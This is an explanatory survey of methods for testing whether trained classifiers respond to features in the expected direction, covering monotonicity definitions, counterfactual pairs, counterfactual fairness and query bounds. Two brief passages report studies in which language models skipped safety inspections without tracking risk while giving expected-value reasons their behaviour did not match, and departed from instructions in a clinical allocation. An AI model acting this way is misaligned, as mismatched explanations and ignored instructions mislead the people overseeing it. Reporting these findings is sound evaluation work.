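# Testing whether trained classifiers respond to the right features in the right direction

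## What the tests ask of a model

Monotonicity checks and counterfactual-consistency checks test whether a trained classifier responds to the right features in the right direction. A classifier is a program that has learned from past examples to sort new cases, such as loan applicants into approved and refused, or emergency patients into levels of urgency. Many classifiers first compute a score, such as a probability of default, and compare it with a cut-off to reach a decision. In a monotonicity check, a tester raises one feature, such as the number of missed payments, and sees which way the score moves. In a counterfactual-consistency check, the tester edits one fact in a case and checks whether the output changes when the fact matters and stays the same when it does not.

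### Why accuracy leaves the question open

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples kept back from training. This accuracy measures how often the model is right on cases like the ones it was trained on. It does not show which features the model relied on, because features tend to be correlated and a model can often reach the same answer from one as from another. It also does not show what the model would do if a single feature changed and the rest stayed the same, because a held-out set rarely contains two cases that differ in only one feature.

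In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to train models that predict survival ten years after treatment. They first surveyed five clinicians and settled on nine features, including tumour stage and the level of the blood marker PSA, that should only lower predicted survival as they rise. An unconstrained model violated that expectation for tumour stage, PSA and a grade of how abnormal the cancer cells look, sometimes even where the training data were plentiful. Another model, trained under monotonicity constraints (rules that force the output to move only one way as a chosen feature rises), met it. On held-out data, both models had a 0.77 chance of ranking a random survivor above a random patient who died.

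This situation is usually called underspecification, meaning that one training procedure can yield many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained image classifiers, language systems and clinical risk predictors, changing only the random seed. Held-out performance hardly changed, but results on stress tests varied far more, sometimes by a factor of ten. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) uses "stress test" to mean an attempt to falsify an explicit statement of how a model should behave, using inputs designed for the purpose. The problem persists with newer methods. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) finds that models with nearly identical performance can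 rely on quite different decision logic.

### Testing without knowing the right answer

A tester who alters a case usually cannot mark the model's new answer right or wrong, because the correct answer is unknown. For example, there is no record of whether a borrower who repaid would still have repaid with one more missed payment. Software engineers had the same problem long before machine learning became common, and they call the missing answer key a test oracle. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed checking how two answers relate, which does not require an oracle. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route from c to a in a network has length 34. This is hard to verify in a large network, but the tester can run the program again from a to c. If every link works in both directions, the two lengths must be equal, so a difference means the program has a bug.

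Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the idea generally: if inputs are related in a known way, the correct answers must also be related in a known way. A model whose outputs break that relation is wrong on at least one of the inputs, though the tester may not know which. They used the records of 1,560 real defendants to ask GPT-3.5-turbo, a long-superseded language model, whether to grant bail. They also wrote versions of each defendant with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but granted it when the record was made worse.

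One violation establishes an error, but a clean result means only that the tester has not found one, as Fluri and colleagues say explicitly. For the route-finding program, equal lengths in both directions follow from arithmetic, whereas the bail model's rule that a worse record should never help a defendant is a judgement, as is the view of five clinicians about PSA. The expected direction has to come from domain knowledge, law or expert opinion, and the tester has to set it before looking at any outputs. If that direction is wrong, a "violation" may be a correct response by the model.

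In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought metamorphic testing into language processing with CheckList, a method and software tool for writing tests. The basic unit is a counterfactual pair, two versions of one case that are meant to differ in a single feature or fact. The tester either changes something relevant and checks that the output moves in the expected direction (a directional test), or changes something irrelevant and checks that the output stays the same (an invariance test). Both tests compare the model's outputs with each other, so they work on unlabelled data.

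Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment models that are now obsolete. For a directional test, they added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets addressed to airlines. A model failed if its score became more positive by more than 0.1. As of November 2019, Google's commercial model failed on 34.6% of cases, Amazon's on 5.0% and Microsoft's on 0.8%. For an invariance test, they swapped one place name for another, and the failure rates were 20.8%, 14.8% and 7.0%, in the same order. They also wrote short test sentences with known labels. The research model BERT was right on 91.5% of the held-out film-review sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 74% of the written sentences in which neutral words separated the negation from the positive word.

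The airline test only forbids movement in the wrong direction, so a model that gave every tweet the same score would pass it, and would pass the place-name test as well. To catch a model that ignores a relevant fact, the tester has to require some movement. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, September 2026) measured how much language models moved when choosing whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system. OpenAI's o3 inspected in 15% of runs when the possible problem was negligible and in 89% when it was severe. When the stated probability of a problem rose from 10% to 70%, its inspection rate rose only from 40% to 53%, and it inspected slightly less often at a probability of 70% than at 40%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also responded weakly to probability, with gains of 14 and 21 points. Yet nearly all the reasons the models wrote for inspecting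 appealed to expected value, which depends on probability.

### Three definitions of monotonicity

The directional requirement can be stated exactly for models that take a table of features as input. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) distinguishes three versions of the requirement and presents a program that generates tests for it. M(x) is the model's output on a case x, and xᵢ is the value of feature i in that case. Suppose the output should rise with the feature (if it should fall, reverse the last inequality).

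- Weak monotonicity in feature i: if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, and xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other feature j, then M(x) ≤ M(x′). Raising the feature, with the other inputs unchanged, never lowers the output.
- Strong monotonicity in feature i: if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ, then M(x) ≤ M(x′). A case with a higher value of the feature never gets a lower output, however the two cases differ otherwise.
- Strong group monotonicity in a set of features F: if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ for every feature j in F, then M(x) ≤ M(x′). A case that is at least as high on every feature in the set never gets a lower output, whatever the features outside the set.

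A violation is a pair of inputs that meets the "if" part and breaks the "then" part. Sharma and Wehrheim call it a counterexample.

Few people would want a model to be strongly monotone in a single feature, because the model could then use no other feature. If two applicants have equal incomes, each income is less than or equal to the other, so the definition requires each output to be less than or equal to the other, which makes the outputs equal. A lender whose model was strongly monotone in income would have to treat everyone on the same income alike, regardless of debts or payment history. Strong group monotonicity is more useful. By the same argument, it requires two cases that agree on every feature in F to get the same output, so it combines a directional requirement on the features in F with an invariance requirement on all the others. This suits a lender who wants income and job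 contract to count and the number of children to make no difference.

In most of the literature, "monotonicity" refers to the weak form, and the word has that meaning from here on unless an adjective qualifies it. The condition that the other inputs stay unchanged is easy to impose on a row of numbers but harder to interpret when features depend on each other.

A model can fit orderly data perfectly and still violate the weak form. Sharma and Wehrheim give a toy example with five past loans, in which applicants with longer job contracts never received smaller loans. A decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, reproduces all five decisions. But for an applicant with an income of $30,000 and no children, it offers a high loan if the contract length is 9 and only a medium loan if it is 10.

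Weak monotonicity does not cover expectations that compare two features. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call the missing property pairwise monotonicity. Their example uses a borrower's number of payments 30 to 59 days late and number of payments over 60 days late. Default risk should rise with both counts, and the longer delay should count for more. They construct a model that matches all the training data and whose predicted risk rises properly with each count taken separately, but it gives a risk of 50% to a borrower with one late payment of each kind and 40% to a borrower with two of the longer kind. No accuracy figure would reveal the fault, because the training data held nobody with one of each. Such a borrower could improve their credit score by waiting another month to pay.

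### Response curves and flip rates

To look for violations, a tester can take one person, vary one feature across its range, and plot the model's output at each value. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced this response curve as an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. Any two points on it form a counterfactual pair. A model is monotone in a feature exactly when no possible person's curve moves against the expected direction.

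Before that, analysts mostly plotted the average of these curves, known as a partial dependence plot. Goldstein and colleagues showed how this average can mislead by simulating 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose steeply with one feature for about half the cases and fell just as steeply for the rest. The fitted model's average curve was nearly flat, as if the feature did not matter, while the individual curves formed two sets sloping opposite ways. This matters for the prostate cancer study because Vallon and colleagues inspected average curves. If an average curve slopes the wrong way at some point, at least one patient's curve must too. An average that slopes the right way throughout is much weaker evidence about individual patients, because other patients' curves can offset the violations.

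When a model returns only a decision, or when the decision is what people care about, testers count flips. The flip rate is the share of counterfactual pairs on which the decision differs:

flip rate = (pairs with two different decisions) ÷ (all pairs)

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines the flip rate for clinical language-model agents by counting changed decisions, and notes that this count ignores the direction of change. Its main agent changed its decision in 8.7% of comparisons between repeated runs of an identical case. Tafveez counts only changes in the direction fixed beforehand, so flip rates from different studies may not be comparable.

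*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) measures direction with two rates. Each pair consists of a harmful item and a minimally edited harmless version, so the right answers always differ. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the model's two verdicts differ, and the correct flip rate is the share on which both verdicts are right. The difference between the two rates is the share of pairs on which the model called the harmful item harmless and the harmless one harmful.

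### A worked example: missed payments

Suppose a credit model uses the number of missed payments to predict default risk, and it predicts 4%, 9%, 7% and 15% for applicants with none, one, two, and three or more. The predicted risk should rise with each missed payment, but it falls between one and two. A tester with 100 applicants adds one missed payment to each of the 92 who have fewer than three.

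| Missed payments | Applicants | Risk before | Risk after one more | Decision if the lender refuses above 10% | Decision if the lender refuses above 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4% | 9% | approved, still approved | approved, then refused |
| 1 | 20 | 9% | 7% | approved, still approved | refused, then approved |
| 2 | 12 | 7% | 15% | approved, then refused | approved, then refused |
| 3 or more | 8 | 15% | no further step | refused | refused |

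Judged by the scores, 20 of the 92 pairs (22%) are violations. The average score over the 92 applicants would not have revealed them, because it rises from 5.5% to 9.3%. A test that added two missed payments at once would not have revealed them either, because 4% rises to 7% and 9% rises to 15%.

Suppose the tester sees only decisions. If the lender refuses loans above 10%, 12 decisions flip, all from approval to refusal, as they should, and the model passes. If the lender refuses above 8%, all 20 applicants with one missed payment flip from refusal to approval when they miss another. The overall flip rate is then 100%, which on its own might look like sensitivity to a relevant fact, but only 78% of the pairs flip the right way. The fault shows up in decisions only if the cut-off is at least 7% and below 9%. A lender could test its decisions at 10%, find no fault, later tighten the cut-off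 to 8% and begin rewarding missed payments without changing the model. Testers should use scores where a model produces them, because they reveal faults that decisions hide.

*Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a medical experiment, run between March and May 2026, in which four language models divided a probability between two patients competing for treatment. The models then learned that Person B, whose clinical prospects were slightly poorer, was a primary caregiver. Their instructions told them to focus on clinical considerations, so their answers should not have changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash moved furthest towards the caregiver on average, but its probability for Person B crossed 50% in only 19% of runs, because in some settings it had started well below 50%. GPT-5-mini shifted less on average but crossed 50% in 81% of runs.

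## What "all else equal" means when features depend on each other

A tester can always raise one number in a row without changing the others, but the new row may not describe a real person. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) states the usual simplifying assumption that features are independent, so any one of them can change without the rest. This is often false in real records. A rise in income lowers a borrower's debt-to-income ratio, and anyone on maternity leave has a job. A tester who changes one feature therefore has to decide how to handle the features that depend on it, and that decision can change the test result from a violation to a pass.

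### Three ways to change one feature

The simplest way to hold all else equal is an input edit, in which the tester overwrites one value and leaves every other value alone. This shows how the program's output depends on that field. A response curve is a series of input edits.

In a recomputed edit, the tester changes the feature and then updates the features that depend on it. This shows, for example, what the model would output if an applicant really earned more. The tester needs to know how the features depend on each other, and the model does not contain that information.

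A tester can also compare real people who differ in the feature, instead of inventing cases. This shows how the model classifies people who actually have the higher value. But these people usually differ in other ways too, including some that nobody recorded. In medicine, for example, doctors may have treated one group more intensively.

Discrimination lawyers and researchers face the same choice when they pick a "comparator", the person or profile whose treatment they compare with the complainant's. *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) distinguishes a *ceteris paribus* comparator ("with all else equal") from a *mutatis mutandis* one ("with the appropriate adjustments being made"). The first, which is standard, corresponds to an input edit, and the second to a recomputed edit.

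Suppose a credit model predicts risk, in percent, as

risk = 2 + 0.05 × income in thousands + 0.5 × debt-to-income ratio in percent

and the expected direction is that risk falls as income rises. An applicant earns 40,000 a year and pays 16,000 of it towards debts, which is a ratio of 40. Suppose also that real applicants who earn 50,000 have an average ratio of 45, because people with higher incomes take on larger mortgages.

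| Case | Income | Yearly debt payments | Ratio | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40,000 | 16,000 | 40 | 24% |
| Input edit: raise income only | 50,000 | 20,000 (implied) | 40 | 24.5% |
| Recomputed edit: hold debts fixed | 50,000 | 16,000 | 32 | 20.5% |
| Average real applicant on the higher income | 50,000 | 22,500 | 45 | 27% |

The input edit gives a violation and the recomputed edit gives a pass because they imply different debt payments, as the debt payments column shows. To keep a ratio of 40 on a larger income, the applicant must pay 4,000 more a year towards debts, so the input edit compares the applicant with someone who earns more but also owes more. It is not at all obvious that this second person should have a lower risk. Whoever wrote "higher income, lower risk" probably meant a raise with the same debts. An expected direction is incomplete until the tester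 specifies which kind of change it applies to.

The model still fails the test for some other applicants. An applicant who earns 40,000 and pays only 1,000 a year towards debts scores 5.25% before the same raise and 5.5% after it, with debts fixed. For a raise from 40,000 to 50,000, the recomputed edit gives a violation whenever debt payments are below 2,000 a year, because the ratio then falls too little to outweigh the positive weight on income.

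### Edits that create impossible people

Changing one feature while holding the others fixed can produce an input that breaks a logical rule linking them. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that awards bonuses using separate yes-or-no columns for "male" and "female". It awards a bonus to any man who met his goals and any woman who met hers. If every employee is one or the other, only the goals matter. But if a tester takes a man who met his goals and switches "male" to "no" without switching "female" to "yes", the employee is now neither, so the classifier denies the bonus and appears to discriminate by sex.

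Ignoring such rules can also hide a fault. Cooper and Bousdira imagine an adoption agency that approves a couple if the child is the same race as both of them, or if the child is a different race from both and they are the same race as each other. For a child of the same race as both parents, switching the field "the parents are of the same race" to "no" doesn't change the decision, so an invariance test passes. But the switch describes an impossible family, and among possible families the agency approves exactly the couples of the same race.

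Restricting the test to possible people is not enough either. Suppose the law allows only women to take three months of parental leave, and a model refuses a bonus to every woman. For a woman on such leave, no possible record differs only in sex, so no counterfactual pair can show that the model refused her because of her sex. Cooper and Bousdira therefore examine the reasons for a decision, where a reason is a set of facts that guarantees it. They call a decision fair if at least one of its most general reasons contains no protected feature. Being on leave guarantees this woman's refusal, but only because it implies that she is a woman. Her sex is the more general reason, so the decision is unfair.

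More often an edit produces a person who is merely unlike anyone in the training data. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studies what models do with such inputs. It criticizes methods including permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when an analyst shuffles one column across all the records. It points out that if the data include both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes the analyst evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Response curves raise the same problem.

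In one simulation, the outcome was equal to one feature plus a little noise. A second feature had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 cases at a time. The second feature barely affected the forests' predictions where there were training data, but it did affect them elsewhere. Almost no training case combined a high value of one feature with a low value of the other, so each tree handled such combinations by extending a prediction from a nearby region that had data. Some trees extended it along the first feature and others along the second, so the average depended on both. In the regions without data, the predictions of neural networks varied widely from one training run to the next. In a larger simulation with ten features, linear models ranked the features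 correctly despite the correlation, while forests and neural networks both overrated the two correlated features.

Hooker and Mentch also found that response curves followed the true relationship fairly well where the data supported them but could depart from it a long way elsewhere. The slope at the far end of a curve may therefore be an artefact of extrapolation, whether it looks right or wrong. A violation there harms nobody if no applicant could have those feature values, but it is a real fault if such applicants are only rare, because the model will eventually score one. For example, Chen and Ye's borrower with one late payment of each kind could exist, even though the training data contained no such borrower.

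One remedy is to draw each curve only over values that are plausible given the person's other features. A tester would have to estimate which values those are, and Hooker and Mentch could calculate them only because they had generated the data themselves. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) offer a method for shuffling. They convert each feature to a score based on its rank, predict that score from the other features, and shuffle only the part the prediction leaves unexplained. In a test on two features with a correlation of 0.95, the new cases stayed in the region the original ones occupied. Their proof that the new cases follow the original distribution assumes that the features depend on each other as normally distributed variables do (a "Gaussian copula"). A tester would have to check that assumption for real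 credit files.

Another remedy is to change related features together. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) studied how to explain credit refusals. Their simulated card applications included the number of overdue accounts in the past six months and in the past twelve. Any account in the six-month count also belongs in the twelve-month count, so raising only the six-month count from zero can create an impossible applicant. They warn that models are unreliable outside the range of the data, and they treat strongly correlated features as a group. For one refused applicant, recent credit inquiries explained 31% of the difference from an accepted profile, and a correlated count over a longer period explained under 6%. They suspected that the correlation had distorted this split and reported a joint share of 36%. A directional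 test could likewise raise a whole group of features at once. This would avoid many unrealistic applicants, but correct responses to some features could hide a wrong response to another.

### Counterfactual fairness

For protected attributes such as race and sex, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the recomputed edit an exact form. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other recorded features, U the unrecorded background factors that affect them, and Ŷ the model's prediction. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a,

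P(Ŷ[A←a](U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′](U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The notation A←a′ means that an imagined intervention sets the attribute to a′ and lets its effects follow. In words, the prediction for this person would have had the same distribution if their race or sex had been different and everything that depends on it had changed accordingly.

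The formula requires a causal model and a probability distribution over the model's background factors U. The model consists of U, the recorded variables V (here A and X), and a set of functions F that compute each recorded variable from its causes. The computation has three steps.

1. Abduction: use the person's record to infer their background factors.
2. Action: replace the equation for the protected attribute with the new value.
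3. Prediction: recompute the features that depend on the attribute and run the model on the result.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. With made-up numbers, suppose a driver's preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for others, and U is aggressiveness. To calculate what X would be if a driver with A = 1 and X = 3 were not in the group, we first infer that U = 2 (abduction), then set A to 0 (action), and then recalculate X as 2 (prediction).

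| Pricing rule | Driver as recorded (A = 1, X = 3) | Input edit (A = 0, X = 3) | Recomputed edit (A = 0, X = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × X, which ignores race | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| 100 × (X − A), which uses race | 200 | 300 | 200 |

The two edits give opposite results. The rule that ignores race passes an invariance test based on input edits, but it charges this driver 100 extra for a taste that comes with group membership. The rule that uses race fails that test, yet it is counterfactually fair because X − A is the driver's aggressiveness. Comparing real people would not settle the matter either, because a driver from outside the group with the same taste for red would have U = 3 and would pay 300 under the second rule for being more aggressive. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) states that the "other things being equal" in counterfactual fairness are the background variables,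 while the recorded features may all change.

Kusner and colleagues tested the definition on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. They assumed that race, sex and an unrecorded factor they called knowledge all affected grades and test scores. They used this causal model to generate students with a different race or sex. When race changed, the predictions of a model trained without race or sex still changed, though less than those of a model that used both. Changing sex barely affected the predictions, because sex had little effect on grades or test scores in the fitted causal model. The two predictors they designed to be fair had typical errors of 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for the model that used all the recorded features.

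These results depend on the causal model, and no data can fully confirm one. Kusner and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even when experiments on every variable are available. A tester can avoid most of the assumptions by using only features that the protected attribute does not affect, but Kusner and colleagues found none in the law school data. The debt-to-income ratio is an easier case because its equation is a definition. To recompute it after editing income, a tester only has to assume that debts stay fixed when income rises.

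The choice of comparison also affects practical results. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) describes a search for favourable discrimination in simulated loan decisions with a known bias. Situation testing, which compares an applicant with people from the other group who have similar records, found cases, while two methods that first recomputed the applicant's record found none.

### The objection to switching race or sex

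Counterfactual fairness assumes that a person's race or sex can be separated from its consequences. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race cannot. She criticises the idea that discrimination is the effect of changing a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same. That idea underlies the usual reading of audit studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a detail such as a name associated with one race. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), algorithmic fairness criteria and American law also use this idea.

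Kohler-Hausmann starts from the view, common among social scientists, that history and social practice, not biology, created racial categories. If so, race affects what other facts about a person mean. Suppose a researcher gives a black and a white applicant the same high school diploma. Segregation has left large differences in average school quality, so an employer may read the two diplomas differently. The researcher could give the black applicant a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school, but this would prompt other assumptions. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that there is no race-neutral way to present credentials. A researcher who somehow removed all these associations would be left with a skin colour or a name that had no social meaning. Disliking either would be like disliking freckles, and would not explain why societies have laws against racial discrimination in particular.

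Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make this argument against causal diagrams. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women applied more often to competitive departments, and the gap vanished within departments. A causal analyst would say that sex affects admission partly through the choice of department and partly directly, and would look for discrimination in the direct effect. This assumes modularity, meaning that each causal link is a separate mechanism that an analyst can change while the others stay the same.

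Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that this holds for sex, which they compare to being Catholic. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection are part of what Catholicism is, rather than results of some separate property of it, so a question that holds all of these fixed is no longer about the effect of being Catholic. They argue that the tendency of more men than women to apply to mathematics departments is also part of what sex is as a social category. Holding department fixed therefore removes part of the category whose effect the analyst wanted to measure.

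Kusner and colleagues had already defended their approach by arguing that an intervention on race is shorthand for a bundle of more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. On this view, an experiment that randomises names changes one part of the bundle, the perception of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe the focus on perception as the predominant view in causal inference. They add that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with unlawful unequal treatment, which matters because such studies could establish or discredit claims in court.

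Kohler-Hausmann says audit studies can still provide evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment, whatever their race. That is a moral premise that the experiment does not supply. The objection matters most where one feature is partly made up of others, and much less for features such as missed payments. The debt-to-income ratio is partly made up of other features, since a raise lowers it by definition, but everyone accepts its formula, while there is no agreed formula for sex.

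### How far a claim about the model goes

A tester can reply that editing an input tests how the model behaves, not how society works. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) separates a person's true features from the inputs that a program receives. The inputs cause the output regardless of how the true features are related. Anyone with access to the model can change the field marked "sex" and rerun the model, even though nobody can change an applicant's sex while holding the rest of her life fixed. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls this distinction between the causal structure of a model and that of the world crucial but easy to overlook.

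The reply works for a narrow claim. If a model refuses a file but approves the same file with only the sex field changed, it uses that field, whatever theory of sex one holds. That would be enough to enforce a rule that simply bars use of the field.

Broader conclusions need more than the result of an input edit. The insurer's first pricing rule passes every input edit of race because race is not one of its inputs, yet it charges one group more for the same driving. The second rule fails the test, even though it charges everyone by how they drive. In the credit example, the score's rise from 24 to 24.5 is a fact about the formula, but calling that rise a violation requires a judgement about borrowers, namely that a better-paid applicant with larger debts should have a lower risk. Kohler-Hausmann's point still holds in a modest form, because the tester's choice of which facts to hold fixed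 already reflects a view of what would make two people alike in the ways that matter.

The reply is weakest when the model's input is text. A written case has no separate field for race or sex, so the tester has to change a name or a pronoun. But a name can also suggest age, class or religion, and the change in wording can itself affect the output, so it is hard to isolate the effect of race or sex.

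## Searching for violations and proving there are none

After choosing the expected direction and what to hold unchanged, a tester looks for pairs of inputs that violate that expectation or tries to prove that none exist. Both are possible when the model takes a table of features as input. A computer can generate thousands of pairs and run the model on each. A tester who can also read the model's weights can sometimes prove that there are no violations.

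### How many random tests are enough

The simplest search draws pairs at random. If a share p of all pairs are violations, one test misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one violation needs this probability to be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 that is 29 tests, for p = 0.01 it is 299, and for p = 0.001 it is 2,995. For small p, 3 ÷ p is a good approximation. The credit model in the missed-payments example, where 22% of the pairs were violations, would need 13 tests.

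By the same formula, if 1,000 random tests find no violations, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of pairs are violations. For a lender that scores 200,000 applicants a year, that could still mean almost 600 people whose risk score would fall if they missed another payment.

The share p depends on both the model and how the tester draws the pairs. In the missed-payments example, adding two payments instead of one cuts p to zero. A tester who picks every feature value uniformly from its range will generate many implausible applicants, and the resulting share may be a poor estimate of the share among the lender's customers. Starting from real records fixes that, but the search then rarely reaches the regions with little data, where models extrapolate.

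### Guarantees for models with yes-or-no features

The sampling formula is only useful if the tester has some idea of p. Property testing, a branch of computer science, provides one for simple models whose n features and output are all 0 or 1. Suppose someone has coded every feature so that 1 is the value that should raise the output. The model is then monotone if changing any feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. A model is ε-far from monotone if making it monotone would require changing its output on at least a fraction ε of the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

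Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues (1999), in *Testing Monotonicity*, analysed a natural test that picks a random input, flips one random feature, and checks whether the two outputs are in the right order. They proved that if a model with n features is ε-far from monotone, at least a share ε/n of these pairs are violations. Repeating the test a number of times proportional to n/ε is therefore enough to detect such a model with high probability, and a monotone model always passes.

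The proof repairs the model and counts the changes:

1. Take one feature and look at every pair of inputs that differ only in it. Wherever the two outputs are in the wrong order, swap them.
2. Do the same for each of the other features in turn. Goldreich and colleagues show that sorting one feature never undoes the sorting of an earlier one, and never increases the number of wrongly ordered pairs in any other feature.
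3. After n rounds the model is monotone. Each swap changed two outputs, so the repair changed at most twice as many outputs as there were violations at the start.

There are n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ neighbouring pairs. If a share δ of them are violations, the repair changes at most δ × n × 2ⁿ outputs, which is a share δn of all inputs. The distance ε is therefore at most δn, so δ is at least ε/n.

If a model with 20 features is 0.1-far from monotone, at least 0.5% of neighbouring pairs violate monotonicity. By the sampling formula, checking 598 random pairs gives a 95% chance of finding a violation, even though there are over a million possible inputs.

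The factor n in the bound comes mostly from not knowing which feature the model responds to in the wrong direction. A model with 20 features that outputs the reverse of one of them is as far from monotone as a model can be, since half its outputs would have to change. Yet only 5% of neighbouring pairs are violations, because only that share differ in the reversed feature. A tester who flips that feature every time finds a violation on the first try. This favours testing features one at a time when only a few have an expected direction.

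These guarantees concern models that are far from monotone and help little with isolated faults. Suppose a model with 20 yes-or-no risk factors flags exactly one combination of 19 of them and clears everyone else, including people with all 20. It has a single violation among 10,485,760 neighbouring pairs, and random search would need to test about 31 million pairs for a 95% chance of finding it. Running the model on all 1,048,576 inputs and comparing every neighbouring pair would take far less computation, and would also prove whether the model is monotone. Checking neighbours is enough because any violation that changes several features includes a one-feature step in the wrong direction. Exhaustive checking becomes impossible as the number of features, or of values each can take, grows.

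Later work reduced the number of queries, where a query means running the model on one input. Khot, Minzer and Safra (2015), in *On Monotonicity Testing and Boolean Isoperimetric type Theorems*, gave a test that needs about √n/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. It compares pairs of inputs that may differ in several features. This is a big improvement for large n, but the newer bound is lower only when n exceeds 1/ε², which is 100 features for ε = 0.1. With 20 features and the same ε, the formulas give about 450 queries for the newer test and 200 for the older one, ignoring constants. Black, Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, in *Directed Isoperimetric Theorems for Boolean Functions on the Hypergrid*, extended the result to features with k ordered values, using about k√n queries for a fixed ε.

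Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* that even a tester who chooses each query in light of earlier answers cannot do much better in the worst case. They constructed two families of functions that are hard to tell apart. Both split the inputs into a huge number of small regions. In the monotone family, the output is constant within each region. In the other family, one secret feature determines the output in every region, in the right direction in about half of them and in the wrong direction in the rest. To tell the families apart, a tester needs two queries in the same region that differ in the secret feature. But changing many more than √n features at once usually moves the query to a different region, so it takes about √n queries to cover all n features.

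A fitted credit model is unlikely to resemble these functions, so real faults may be easier to find than in the worst case. A more practical problem is that some testers cannot choose their inputs. Goldreich and colleagues showed that a tester with only random labelled examples needs on the order of √(2ⁿ/ε) of them when ε is small, a number that doubles with every two extra features. This is why a lender can't check monotonicity just by looking through a file of past decisions.

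### Computing violations on a stand-in model

A tester can do better than random search by using information about where the model changes its output. Sharma and Wehrheim do this without inspecting the model's internals, in a procedure they call verification-based testing. They train a decision tree to imitate the model, use a solver to find violations in the tree, and test those violations on the real model.

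1. **Collect outputs.** The program runs the model on a set of inputs, 90% of them random and 10% from the training data, and records the predictions.
2. **Train a stand-in.** It fits a decision tree to those predictions.
3. **Compute candidate violations.** It translates the tree into logical rules for two applicants, adds the condition that the pair violates monotonicity, and passes everything to Z3, a solver that either finds values satisfying all the conditions or establishes that none exist.
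4. **Vary the candidates.** It asks Z3 for further solutions, either by forbidding the values already found or by forcing the applicants down different branches of the tree.
5. **Check them on the real model.** If the real model also violates monotonicity on a candidate pair, the program reports the pair and stops.
6. **Retrain.** If no candidate holds up, the program adds the real model's outputs on those inputs to the tree's training data wherever the two disagreed, and returns to step 2.

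For the loan example described earlier, the rules include "if the contract length is below 10 and income is at least 30, the loan is high" and "if the contract length is at least 10 and income is below 50, the loan is medium". The added condition is that two applicants have equal incomes, the second has at least as long a contract as the first, and the second gets a smaller loan. Z3 returns an income of 30 with contract lengths of 9 and 10. A random search over all incomes and contract lengths might take a while to find this violation. Further queries return lengths of 8 and then 7 for the first applicant.

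Every violation this method reports is real, because the program has confirmed it on the model under test. Finding no violations is weaker evidence, because Z3 proves only that the tree has none, and the model may differ from the tree. For seven of the 90 models that Sharma and Wehrheim tested, the program stopped at once because its first tree was monotone.

Those 90 models came from applying nine training methods to ten public datasets, on subjects such as income, diabetes, mammograms and house prices. Eight of the methods were standard ones from the scikit-learn library, including neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. The ninth was LightGBM, which builds ensembles of decision trees, with its monotonicity constraints switched on. Each test allowed all the features with an expected direction to rise together while the others stayed fixed. Sharma and Wehrheim compared their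 method with adaptive random testing, which generates random pairs and favors those far from the pairs already chosen, and with property-based testing, which used Hypothesis, a Python tool that searches for inputs that violate a stated property. They limited each of these two methods to about 1,000 tests and ran everything ten times.

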